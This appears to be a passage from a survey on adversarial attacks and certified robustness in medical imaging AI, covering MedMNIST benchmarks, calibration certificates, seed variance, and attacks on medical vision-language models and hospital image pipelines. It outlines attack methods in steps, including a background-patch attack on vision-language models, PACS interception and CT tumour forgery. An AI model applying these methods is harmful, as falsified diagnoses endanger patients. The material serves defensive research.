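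When exact analysis is impossible, as with networks that outline the lungs in X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues offer a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on random inputs and builds a set that should contain the output for a new random input with, for example, 99.9% probability. This resembles probabilistic robustness more than a certificate against attack, because an attacker can search for the remaining 0.1% of inputs, whose outputs may fall outside the set.

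Even an exact proof may fail in deployment, because it usually assumes ideal arithmetic, while real software rounds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested networks with planted faults that numerical details of the computation could trigger. For all but one of these faults, a verifier described as sound and complete wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy.

### CalCErt and stated confidence

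A doctor may act on a model's confidence as well as its diagnosis. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit how far an attack can worsen calibration on 11 MedMNIST datasets.

They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. For perturbations with an l2 length of up to R, they bound the difference by

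bound = clean difference + statistical margin + L · R

L is meant to be the maximum rate at which confidence can change. Suppose a bin holds 100 images with 85% accuracy and 90% average confidence. The difference between accuracy and confidence on these clean images is 0.05, and the statistical margin at the paper's settings is 0.14. With L = 1 and R = 0.1, the radius used in the tests, the bound is 0.29. A change of that radius, spread evenly over a 28×28 colour image, shifts each value by only half a brightness step.

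The guarantee holds only if L limits the gradient's length everywhere within the radius. Fillioux and colleagues instead use the length at the unaltered image, which they describe as a first-order approximation. The gradient can be tiny where the model is confident and much larger a short distance away, so this value can be too low.

In a two-class model whose confidence is the sigmoid of a score z, z = 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% and a slope of 0.0066. If a permitted perturbation can lower z by 5, a linear estimate from the gradient gives a fall in confidence of 3 percentage points, but the actual fall is 49, to 50%. Overconfidence therefore makes the bound look tight, just as it can make the gradient too small for PGD to use.

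The statistical margin bounds the chance error from using a finite number of images, but not the effect of an attacker deliberately changing predictions. With a true L, an image's label could not change while its confidence stayed above 50%. With an estimated L, or at lower confidence, labels may change and accuracy may fall by far more than the margin.

The test results are consistent with this reading. For vision transformers, 90% to 99% of bins stayed within the bound on eight datasets. Results were worse on the three organ datasets, which Fillioux and colleagues treat as shifted data. There, only 23% of bins stayed within the bound for a ResNet-18 under PGD. None of the attacks was designed to damage calibration, so one that was might push more bins outside the bound.

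CalCErt thus certifies only in a loose sense. Its bound is a prediction that held in most tests on familiar data, and more reliably than two simpler predictions based on perturbed images. As Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge, it also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis under attack. A program that labelled every DermaMNIST image a nevus with 67% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated under any attack, because about 67% of the images are nevi.

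### Ten seeds, ten different results

A valid certificate applies to one set of weights. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images, so training with a different seed produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

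| Budget ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 (1.5/255) | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 (1.8/255) | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 (2.0/255) | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so the differences in robustness were not visible from clean accuracy. Networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6%, so the choice of images does not explain those differences.

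The spread depends heavily on the budget, ε. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by about 30 points for every 0.001, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to networks whose limits differ by roughly 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. This modest difference in robustness looks very large at a single ε on the steepest part of the curve. On photographs of Martian frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

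Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that reported gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The comparison is suggestive but not like for like, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the networks in those papers were trained for robustness, which may reduce the variation. Le and Cao did not test any medical images.

A certificate for the exact model a hospital runs remains valid regardless of how models trained from other seeds would perform. It no longer applies once the manufacturer retrains the model, even with the same data and code. Variation between seeds is a bigger problem for claims that one architecture or training method is more robust than another. If the standard deviation between seeds is 11.8 points, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so a 10-point lead is weak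 evidence. Measuring the lead with a standard error of 5 points would take about 11 networks per method, or 67 if the standard deviation between seeds were 28.9 points. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam verified one network of each kind per dataset, so their results describe those particular networks and not the architectures.

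## What small images and small test sets cannot show

MedMNIST's small images make exact verification, repeated training runs and most of the comparisons in earlier sections feasible. But shrinking an image can remove the signs of disease and change what a perturbation budget means. Some test sets are also too small to show whether one defence is better than another or the difference is due to chance.

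### What shrinking removes

DermaMNIST is made from skin photographs that measure 600×450 pixels. In the 28×28 version, each pixel replaces a patch about 21 pixels wide and 16 high, so lesions look narrower than in the original photographs. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) argue in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* that this resolution captures too little of a lesion's structure.

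The loss is greater in RetinaMNIST, where each pixel replaces 62×62 original pixels. Early diabetic eye disease shows up as microaneurysms, which are tiny red dots. Suppose that one is 12 pixels wide and differs from its surroundings by 0.2 of the brightness range. If shrinking averages each patch, the dot changes the new pixel by

0.2 × (12 × 12) / (62 × 62) = 0.0075

That is 1.9 brightness steps. An attacker with the usual budget of 4/255 could erase the dot or add a false one. At this size a perturbation too small to see can be larger than the sign of the disease, so a network that withstands 4/255 cannot respond to signs this faint.

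For the organ datasets, Yang and colleagues cropped CT slices around one organ and resized every crop to 28×28, which removes most information about the organ's true size. If a liver crop is 200 mm wide, each pixel is about 7 mm wide. *Liver tumor segmentation based on 3D convolutional neural network with dual scale* reports that the smallest tumours in the source scans have a volume of 38 mm³, equivalent to a sphere about 4 mm across. A network can classify the organ correctly without detecting such a tumour, so its score doesn't measure tumour detection.

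### What ε means in a CT scan

CT scanners measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU). Water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Yang and colleagues converted these values to 8-bit greyscale with an "abdominal window", which spreads a limited range of HU over 256 brightness levels and turns lower values black and higher values white.

*H-DenseUNet* (2017), a network that outlines liver tumours in the same collection of scans, uses a range of −200 to 250 HU. With that window, one brightness step is 450/255 = 1.8 HU, and a budget of 4/255 is 7 HU. Other windows give the same ε a different physical size:

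| Range shown | Width | 4/255 equals |
|---|---|---|
| Typical brain window | 80 HU | 1.3 HU |
| Abdominal window above | 450 HU | 7 HU |
| Typical lung window | 1,500 HU | 24 HU |
| Full 12-bit scale | 4,095 HU | 64 HU |

In the liver scans, tumour and healthy liver differ by 32 HU on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 HU. An attacker who brightens the darker tissue by 7 HU and darkens the brighter tissue by 7 HU removes 14 HU of that contrast. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, this is enough to hide about a fifth of the tumours. A budget of 8/255 removes 28 HU, most of the average contrast. The usual assumption that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged fails for tumours that can be hidden this way, though it remains reasonable for naming organs.

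### Whether larger images are easier to attack

The linear X-ray classifier from earlier has 784 weights of ±0.05, and a perturbation of 4/255 moves its score by 0.615. A 224×224 image needs 50,176 weights, and if they are the same size, the same perturbation moves the score by 39.4. This larger shift doesn't necessarily make the classifier more vulnerable, because the clean score may have grown as well.

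Suppose software enlarges the X-ray by repeating each pixel in an 8×8 block, which adds no information. The clean score rises from 0.5 to 32, but the attacker needs a perturbation of 3.3/255 to flip the diagnosis at either size. In this example, enlargement does not make the classifier easier to attack.

The 64 copies of a pixel need not have equal weights. If half have a weight of +0.15 and half −0.05, the average weight is still 0.05 and the clean score is still 32. But an attacker can now push the two halves in opposite directions and needs a change of only 1.6/255. Training on clean images does little to discourage such weights, because they don't affect the score until someone changes the copies separately.

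Real high-resolution images do contain more information, which creates a different risk. Suppose that each pixel differs from the midpoint by μ on average, upward in one class and downward in the other, with independent random variation of 0.2. A classifier that adds up n pixels is correct about 97.7% of the time when

√n · μ / 0.2 = 2

Reaching the same clean accuracy requires a per-pixel signal of μ = 3.6/255 at 28×28, but only 0.46/255 at 224×224. Because the classifier can rely on a signal about eight times weaker in the larger image, an attacker can reverse that signal with a perturbation about one eighth as large.

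This argument fails when neighbouring pixels vary together, as they usually do in medical images. Adding up pixels then cancels less of the random variation, so very faint evidence is less useful. If all 64 pixels in each block vary identically, the classifier again has only 784 independent measurements.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic experiment on how far these effects matter in practice, reported in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images to four sizes from 64×64 to 400×400, then trained 192 networks, each at one size, covering four architectures with and without defences. For each network they found the mean squared change per value that let PGD fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

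For the most robust network at each size, that figure fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the AI-generated images. The table gives the results as the typical change per value (the square root of the mean squared change) and the total l2 length.

| Images | Change per value, 64×64 → 400×400 | l2 length, 64×64 → 400×400 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 → 1.7/255 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
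| Food | 4.5/255 → 1.9/255 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2/255 → 0.4/255 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

Attacks on larger images needed a smaller change to each pixel but a larger overall perturbation, measured by l2 norm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as images grow. That is true when measured by the change per pixel, which is closer to what a viewer might notice, but under a fixed l2 budget attacks would become harder.

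The ranking of the networks also changed with image size. On the AI-generated images, an adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust of all 16 networks at 64×64 but the weakest of the four adversarially trained ones at 400×400, so someone who tested only small images would have chosen the wrong network for 400×400 images.

Geometry alone does not explain these results. An older theorem holds that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images. For an image with n values, a mean squared change of γ fools the classifier with probability at least

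1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If U stays limited, this approaches 1 as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes instead occupy a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially with n. U then grows so fast that the bound falls below zero and gives no information. Robust classifiers for large images may therefore exist, even though these experiments did not produce them.

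Other results on photographs are mixed. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared images at 56, 112 and 224 pixels and also found that larger ones may be easier to attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained networks on images from 192 to 384 pixels, without retraining them for each size. Robust accuracy under an l-infinity budget was highest at 256 or 288 pixels, above the training size, so larger images are not always easier to attack, at least for adversarially trained networks.

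*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack's perturbations became easier for a detector to recognise as images grew from 32 to 128 pixels, but those of two other attacks did not. The paper argues that results on low-resolution images may not apply in practice. None of these four studies tested medical images.

A paper that reports results "at 224×224" may have used 28×28 images enlarged to that size, which adds no detail. Yang and colleagues did this for their own MedMNIST benchmark, and it raised ResNet-18's average accuracy over twelve datasets only from 81.9% to 82.1%. More detailed versions of MedMNIST were released in January 2024. MedViT's robustness tests date from 2023, so they probably used enlarged images too.

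### How much of a difference is chance

The two-dimensional MedMNIST datasets range from 780 images to 236,386, as *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024) notes, and the test sets are only part of that. If a network's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent test images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

On RetinaMNIST's 400 test images, MedViT's feature mixing raised accuracy under PGD from 14.5% to 18.0%, or from 58 correct images to 72. The standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is

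√(1.76² + 1.92²) = 2.6 points

The gain of 3.5 points is 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 8.6 points. If the two versions were equally robust, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. A test would need about 1,700 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

The two networks were tested on the same 400 images, however, so a paired comparison could be more precise. It uses only the images that one network classified correctly and the other did not. If there are D such images, the 14-image lead is 14/√D standard errors, which would be convincing only if D were at most about 51. Authors could settle such questions without running new experiments by publishing the result for each image.

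The next table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 50%, where sampling error is largest, and the smallest statistically significant difference between two independent results.

| Dataset | Test images | Margin for one result | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 156 | ±7.8 points | 11.1 points |
| RetinaMNIST | 400 | ±4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 624 | ±3.9 points | 5.5 points |
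| OCTMNIST | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| DermaMNIST | 2,005 | ±2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| PathMNIST | 7,180 | ±1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| OrganAMNIST | 17,778 | ±0.7 points | 1.0 point |

The margin of error for OrganAMNIST is too narrow. Its test images come from only 70 CT scans, about 254 images per scan, and a network that misclassifies one slice from a patient will probably misclassify others. If the correlation in correctness between images from the same scan is just 0.05, the margin grows from 0.7 to 2.7 points.

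Balanced accuracy has a similar problem. DermaMNIST's test set contains 23 dermatofibromas, a rare benign lesion, and 1,341 ordinary moles. One more correct dermatofibroma raises balanced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while one more correct mole raises it by 0.01. If the network recognises half of each class, balanced accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points, twice that of plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is still the better measure, but estimating it precisely requires more images of rare diseases.

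Testing on many datasets also makes false positives more likely. If a new defence is no better or worse than the old one, comparing them on twelve independent datasets at the usual 5% threshold has a 46% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference.

These calculations leave out variation between training runs. Shehu and colleagues handled it better than most. They trained each main network with four random seeds and decided beforehand to call two networks different only if the gap between them passed a statistical test and exceeded 1.05 points, the change they had seen when they retrained an identical network. More seeds do not make up for a small test set, though, because every run is tested on the same images.

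### The classifier that ignores the image

A classifier that always answers "nevus" scores 66.9% on DermaMNIST, with or without an attack. A verification tool would certify all its predictions as robust at any ε, so papers need to report this baseline alongside both certification results and robust accuracy.

An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 73.5% on DermaMNIST, so it makes only a fifth fewer errors than the program that ignores the image. DermaMNIST therefore does not fit Yang and colleagues' statement that their datasets have "no severe class imbalance" and that accuracy could serve as a good metric.

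Image corruption can push a network below the score it would get by always predicting the most common class, even without an attacker. Shehu and colleagues tested three compact convolutional networks on the most severe MedMNIST-C corruptions of DermaMNIST, and all three scored below that baseline of 66.9%.

A classifier with lower accuracy can still be more useful. Shehu and colleagues changed only the decision rule of their small transformer, removing the advantage that common classes get from their frequency. The share of melanomas it recognised rose from 31% to 56%, while the share of moles it recognised fell from 95% to 80%. Balanced accuracy rose by 13.2 points, but plain accuracy fell by 4.8 points, to within 3 points of the constant score. Two robustness papers that use different decision rules can therefore reach different conclusions about the same network.

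### Duplicates, scanner differences and wrong labels

DermaMNIST takes its images from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 photographs of 7,470 lesions, some of which appear several times from different angles or at different magnifications. Abhishek and colleagues used the original file names to find that DermaMNIST's makers had not kept all photographs of each lesion in the same set. The training and test sets share 641 lesions, which account for 886 images.

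They also looked for duplicates that did not appear in the records. Software ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity, and a person checked the 1,000 most similar pairs. They found 18 more duplicate pairs, five of them split between the training and test sets.

Their corrected version, DermaMNIST-C, moves the affected images into the training set, which shrinks the test set by 39%, from 2,005 images to 1,227. At 28×28, ResNet-18 scores 82.5% on the corrected version and 73.5% on the original. Both the training and test images changed, so the increase does not show that duplicates had made the test harder, and Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores.

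A second version, DermaMNIST-E, trains on all of HAM10000 and tests on 1,511 images from a later skin-lesion challenge. ResNet-18 scores 67.6% there.

Duplicates may also distort conclusions about resolution. Shehu and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on the original DermaMNIST split at several sizes, and its accuracy rose from 77.4% at 28 pixels to 90.0% at 224. Abhishek and colleagues made the same change in resolution and found that ResNet-18's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points on DermaMNIST-C and 0.9 points on DermaMNIST-E. At high resolution, a network may recognise a particular lesion from training instead of the disease, but the two groups also trained their networks differently, which could explain the gap. Running Shehu's procedure on DermaMNIST-C would test whether duplicates are responsible.

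The effect on robust accuracy could be even larger, because robust overfitting may make a network do much better under attack on its training images than on new ones. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 70% on lesions it saw in training and 40% on new ones. If 39% of the test images show lesions it saw in training, its measured robust accuracy is 52%, which overstates its robustness on new patients by 12 points.

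The organ datasets have a different flaw. Fillioux and colleagues note that the collection's training and test scans differ in some respects. The scans come from several hospitals and scanners, with slices spaced 0.45 to 6 mm apart. Coronal and sagittal images cut across the stack of slices, so their vertical detail depends on that spacing.

Low robust accuracy on these datasets may therefore be due to unfamiliar scans as well as the attack. The three datasets also show the same patients from different directions, so a defence that works on all three has not passed three independent tests.

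Wrong labels are harder to find, because checking them requires an expert. HAM10000's labels are relatively reliable because its diagnoses were confirmed by tissue examination, specialised microscopy, follow-up visits or expert consensus. The labels in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs from two online atlases, were not confirmed in any of these ways. When two dermatologists reviewed 504 of its images, they judged 3.4% to be mislabelled.

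Abhishek and colleagues also found 93 pairs of very similar images in Fitzpatrick17k with different diagnoses, some of them exact copies. If two identical images have different labels, any classifier must get at least one wrong. The same is true of a robust classifier when two images with different labels differ by less than its perturbation budget.

Wrong test labels can also make real progress look smaller. If 10% of the labels in a two-class task are reversed at random, a true robust accuracy of 60% appears as 58% and 70% appears as 66%, so a 10-point improvement looks like 8 points.

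In their label-noise benchmark, Ma and colleagues compared ten training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels on seven medical datasets, including DermaMNIST, PathMNIST and OrganCMNIST. Performance dropped substantially when many labels were wrong and when the errors came from real annotators. Artificial label errors on clean MedMNIST data therefore do not fully represent clinical ones, which is why they added real retinal and chest X-ray collections.

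### Medical vision-language models

Some newer medical systems take an image and a question and reply in ordinary text. These vision-language models often build on CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar embeddings (lists of numbers) for matching images and captions. The systems have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker tries to make them write a plausible but false report.

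*Medusa* (2025) attacks systems that search a medical library for the texts whose embeddings are closest to an image's, then use a language model to write an answer from those texts. The attacker changes the X-ray so that its embedding moves toward texts describing a chosen false diagnosis and away from the correct reports. In this transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on several substitute encoders.

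The tests covered pneumonia reports and edema diagnosis, with three search models and two language models. With suitable settings, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The language model can write a false report even when it works as intended, because it has received the wrong evidence.

*When Background Matters* (2026) leaves the diseased area untouched. Its attack works in four steps:

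1. A segmentation model marks the diagnostically important region.
2. The attacker selects the ten largest square patches outside that region.
3. PGD changes only those patches, by up to 16/255, so that four CLIP encoders produce embeddings close to those of a picture containing the false diagnosis as text.
4. An extra loss term draws the model's attention from the diseased region to the altered background.

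The attack was tested on 1,000 images from X-ray, CT, MRI, dermoscopy, mammography and ultrasound. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the attack had changed the diagnosis while keeping the report plausible. The table gives average grades at three budgets.

| Target model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, general, open weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
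| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general, closed | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1, medical | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

These grades do not show how many correct diagnoses the attack reversed, because they are not error rates and a model can also make mistakes on unaltered images. The rise with the budget still suggests that the perturbation itself has an effect. Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these results do not show how vulnerable the replacements are.

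No study described here tests whether a ranking on MedMNIST predicts a ranking of vision-language models, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. MedMNIST comparisons mostly measure white-box attacks on small networks with a fixed set of labels. The attacks on vision-language models described above transfer from other encoders, exploit a search step or a large background, and target free text. When one organ nearly fills a 28×28 crop, there is little background to alter. Even among ordinary classifiers, which network was most robust in the 2026 resolution experiments depended on the task and the image size.

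General mechanisms carry over from small benchmarks better than rankings do. Bortsova and colleagues found that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer between medical classifiers, and both new attacks use publicly available encoders as substitutes for the target model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found undefended CLIP encoders fragile. On the food and AI-generated images at 64×64, fooling a CLIP-based classifier took only a third to a fifth of the mean squared change needed to fool the next most fragile undefended network.

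### What small benchmarks are good for

Small benchmarks are well suited to showing that a defence fails. Suppose a defence has a reported robust accuracy of 60% on RetinaMNIST, and a new attack within the same budget lowers it to 10%. With 400 test images, the difference is 17 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to sampling error. Test images that duplicate training images can't explain the failure either, since they should have been easier to classify. If the defence's designers claimed that it works for medical images in general, one such failure disproves the claim.

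A failure at 28×28 is weaker evidence against a method that depends on fine detail, such as a cleaner that compares an image at several scales, because the method might still work at its intended resolution. Good results at 28×28 support claims only about images of that size.

Small images allow better tests as well as faster ones, because they need less computation. A convolutional layer does 64 times as much work on a 224×224 image as on a 28×28 one. For the small transformer of Shehu and colleagues, the number of image patches rises from 49 to 3,136, and the computation needed to compare every patch with every other rises about 4,000-fold. The computing time for one convolutional network at 224×224 could cover dozens at 28×28, enough to measure variation between seeds, try several adaptive attacks and repeat another group's experiment. Fixed training and test splits make such repetitions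 comparable, even when the splits are flawed.

It is sensible to attack a new defence at 28×28 first, where finding a failure takes little compute, and to repeat the attacks on the detailed 224×224 versions only if the defence holds. For skin lesions, the second test should use a split in which no lesion appears in both the training and test sets.

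## Who could alter a clinical image, and what a wrong reading costs

In a benchmark test, the attacker already has the image and usually the model's weights. In a hospital, an attacker needs a motive and has to get access to an image before the classifier processes it. The harm from a wrong reading depends on what the hospital does with the classifier's output.

### From scanner to report

A scanner sends its images to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a server that stores them and passes them to radiologists' screens. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps this network and the places where someone could break into it. AI makes the images' route longer, as in NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, where hospitals send images to a shared platform. The platform forwards each image to a suitable AI product, which sends back the interpreted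 image.

| Point on the route | Who could interfere | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | The person holding the camera, by choosing the angle or putting a patch on the lens | Trial and error for the angle, a similar model to design the patch |
| Scanner's workstation | Technicians, service engineers, intruders | A password or a software flaw |
| Cable from scanner to archive | Anyone who gets into the room | A small computer, and traffic without encryption |
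| Archive | Administrators, other departments, outsiders if it is connected to the internet | Login details or a software flaw |
| Transfer to the classifier | Staff of the hospital, platform or AI supplier, intruders | Access to the account that moves the images |
| Classifier's answer | The same people | Access to the results, but no knowledge of the model |
| Radiologist's screen | Someone who has infected the viewing software | A change that convinces a person |

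Anyone with access to an image can swap or damage it. To compute an adversarial perturbation, an attacker also needs the classifier's weights, a substitute model or many outputs from the real classifier. Someone who alters a CT scan in the archive must also account for how the software prepares the scan, because brightness windowing and resizing change the perturbation before it reaches the network.

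An intruder who can edit a classifier's results does not need to perturb the image. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warns that attackers could manipulate the results of image analysis. Changing "cancer" to "no finding" in the output is easier than computing a perturbation, and adversarial training does not prevent it. Perturbations are most useful to people who are allowed to submit images but cannot alter the software that reads them, as Finlayson and Kohane also point out.

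Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these routes with a hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it over Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted its images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes they also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". The test covered one hospital several years ago, so it cannot show how many hospitals are as exposed today.

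### Billing fraud and other motives

Finlayson and Kohane expect people to alter clinical images for money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one study estimated fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and treatments, and some providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they gave. If insurers start to require an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, providers will have a reason to fool the algorithm.

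One of their examples is a dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure. A court in Florida sentenced one such doctor to 22 years in prison for more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier called it suspicious, a dishonest doctor could perturb photographs of harmless moles until the classifier flagged them.

Drug companies could perturb the chest scans in a trial so that a classifier reports smaller tumours. Insurers might want false negatives. If an insurer must cover eye surgery whenever a classifier finds diabetic retinopathy, perturbing mildly positive images so that they are classified as negative would save it money.

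A cheat could instead send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, but that is easier to catch. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's older ones or search for earlier submissions of the same picture. Perturbing the patient's own image leaves those details intact. If the cheat also picks borderline moles, even an expert reviewer may be unable to say that the classifier was wrong.

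*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) also describes cases that fall short of obvious fraud. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, which insurers would probably refuse to cover. A dermatologist, who is free to choose the camera angle, could choose one that gets a payment approved. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs an opioid might choose phrases that get past an insurer's risk model.

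Finlayson and colleagues consider this informal gaming extremely common, but they knew of no advanced adversarial attack in health care. They argue more convincingly that people have a motive for such attacks than that they have an opportunity. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) calls the imaging scenario hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals.

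*The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes software that compares billing codes with patients' records to find suspicious claims. Someone trying to get a false claim past such software has reason to change the codes and wording rather than the images.

A provider would also rarely have the weights of the insurer's model. Liu and colleagues fooled a simple network on about a third of tissue images within 50 queries, but an insurer might well notice if a provider submitted 50 versions of the same image.

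### Attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers

To show that such attacks were feasible, Finlayson and Kohane trained three classifiers, one each for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Each was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD and limited the changes to 0.02, about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box attacks, they computed the changes on a second, separately trained ResNet-50.

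They also designed visible patches, optimising each one over the whole training set to work on any image, in any position and at any rotation. As a control, they made ordinary patches from the real images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target class. The table gives accuracy.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
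| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The black-box attacks used a substitute model with the same architecture as the target, so the results apply to an outsider who knows that architecture. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well when the two models differ in architecture or training data.

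Accuracy also understates the damage on chest X-rays. The ordinary patch left accuracy at 92.1%, probably because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. The adversarial patches pushed the AUC almost to zero, so the classifier ranked healthy patients above sick ones.

Anyone who looked at a patched image would notice the patch, so the threat is to systems that process images without a human viewer. For example, an eye doctor could stick a patch on the camera lens to make an outside company's software call every patient diseased. The camera's original image would also contain the patch, so comparing the two would not reveal the tampering.

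### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to fool radiologists as well as software. Their program cuts a small block out of a lung scan, blanks its centre and has a neural network fill the gap. One network, trained on 169 large nodules expanded to 11,323 examples by rotation and shifting, fills the gap with a tumour. The other, trained on tiny benign nodules, fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise to match the scanner's own and pastes the block back.

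Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered. The AI model had won a 2017 lung cancer competition with a $1 million prize. The table counts answers per scan.

| Scans | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 readings reported cancer | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings reported none | 26 of 30 |
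| 10 with real cancer | 29 of 30 readings reported cancer | 10 of 10 |
| 10 with no cancer | 30 of 30 readings reported none | 10 of 10 |

The paper's text gives a higher success rate for removal, 94% in the introduction and 95.8% in the results. It also describes the AI as completely fooled, although the AI still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans from which Mirsky and colleagues had removed it.

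The radiologists agreed that about a third of the false tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. According to the results section, adding cancer still worked 70% of the time and removing it 90%. These figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. A simpler forgery, made by a program that pasted in a tumour from another patient, failed. One radiologist recognised all ten such fakes but also called three of ten real cancers fake.

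Robust accuracy does not measure resistance to this attack, because the program changes what the scan shows, while an adversarial perturbation leaves the correct diagnosis visible. Adversarial training would not help, since a classifier that reports a tumour where the image contains a convincing one is working as intended. A certificate would not help either, since it covers only changes within a small size limit.

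A digital signature would help detect changes to an image. The scanner would compute the signature from the image and a secret key, and the viewing software would check that it still matches the image. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them.

### Altered mammograms and the radiologists who looked for them

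In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on mammograms. Using 4,346 images from 1,284 women, they trained a classifier with an AUC of 0.82. They also trained two other networks to insert signs of cancer into normal images or remove them from cancerous ones.

The classifier was correct on 363 of the real test images, and its output changed on the altered versions of 251 of them (69%). It classified 42 of 44 cancer images as normal after the cancer was removed, and 209 of 319 normal images as cancer after one was inserted. Zhou and colleagues count these changes as the classifier being fooled. As with the CT scans, though, a perfect classifier's output would change too if the forgery were convincing.

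The classifier separated the forged signs better than the real ones, with an AUC of 0.94 on the altered images. This may be because the forgeries were clearer than real disease.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether 436 images, half of them altered, were real or fake. After studying 100 real images, each shown beside its forgery and the difference between the two, they judged 440 new images.

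| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

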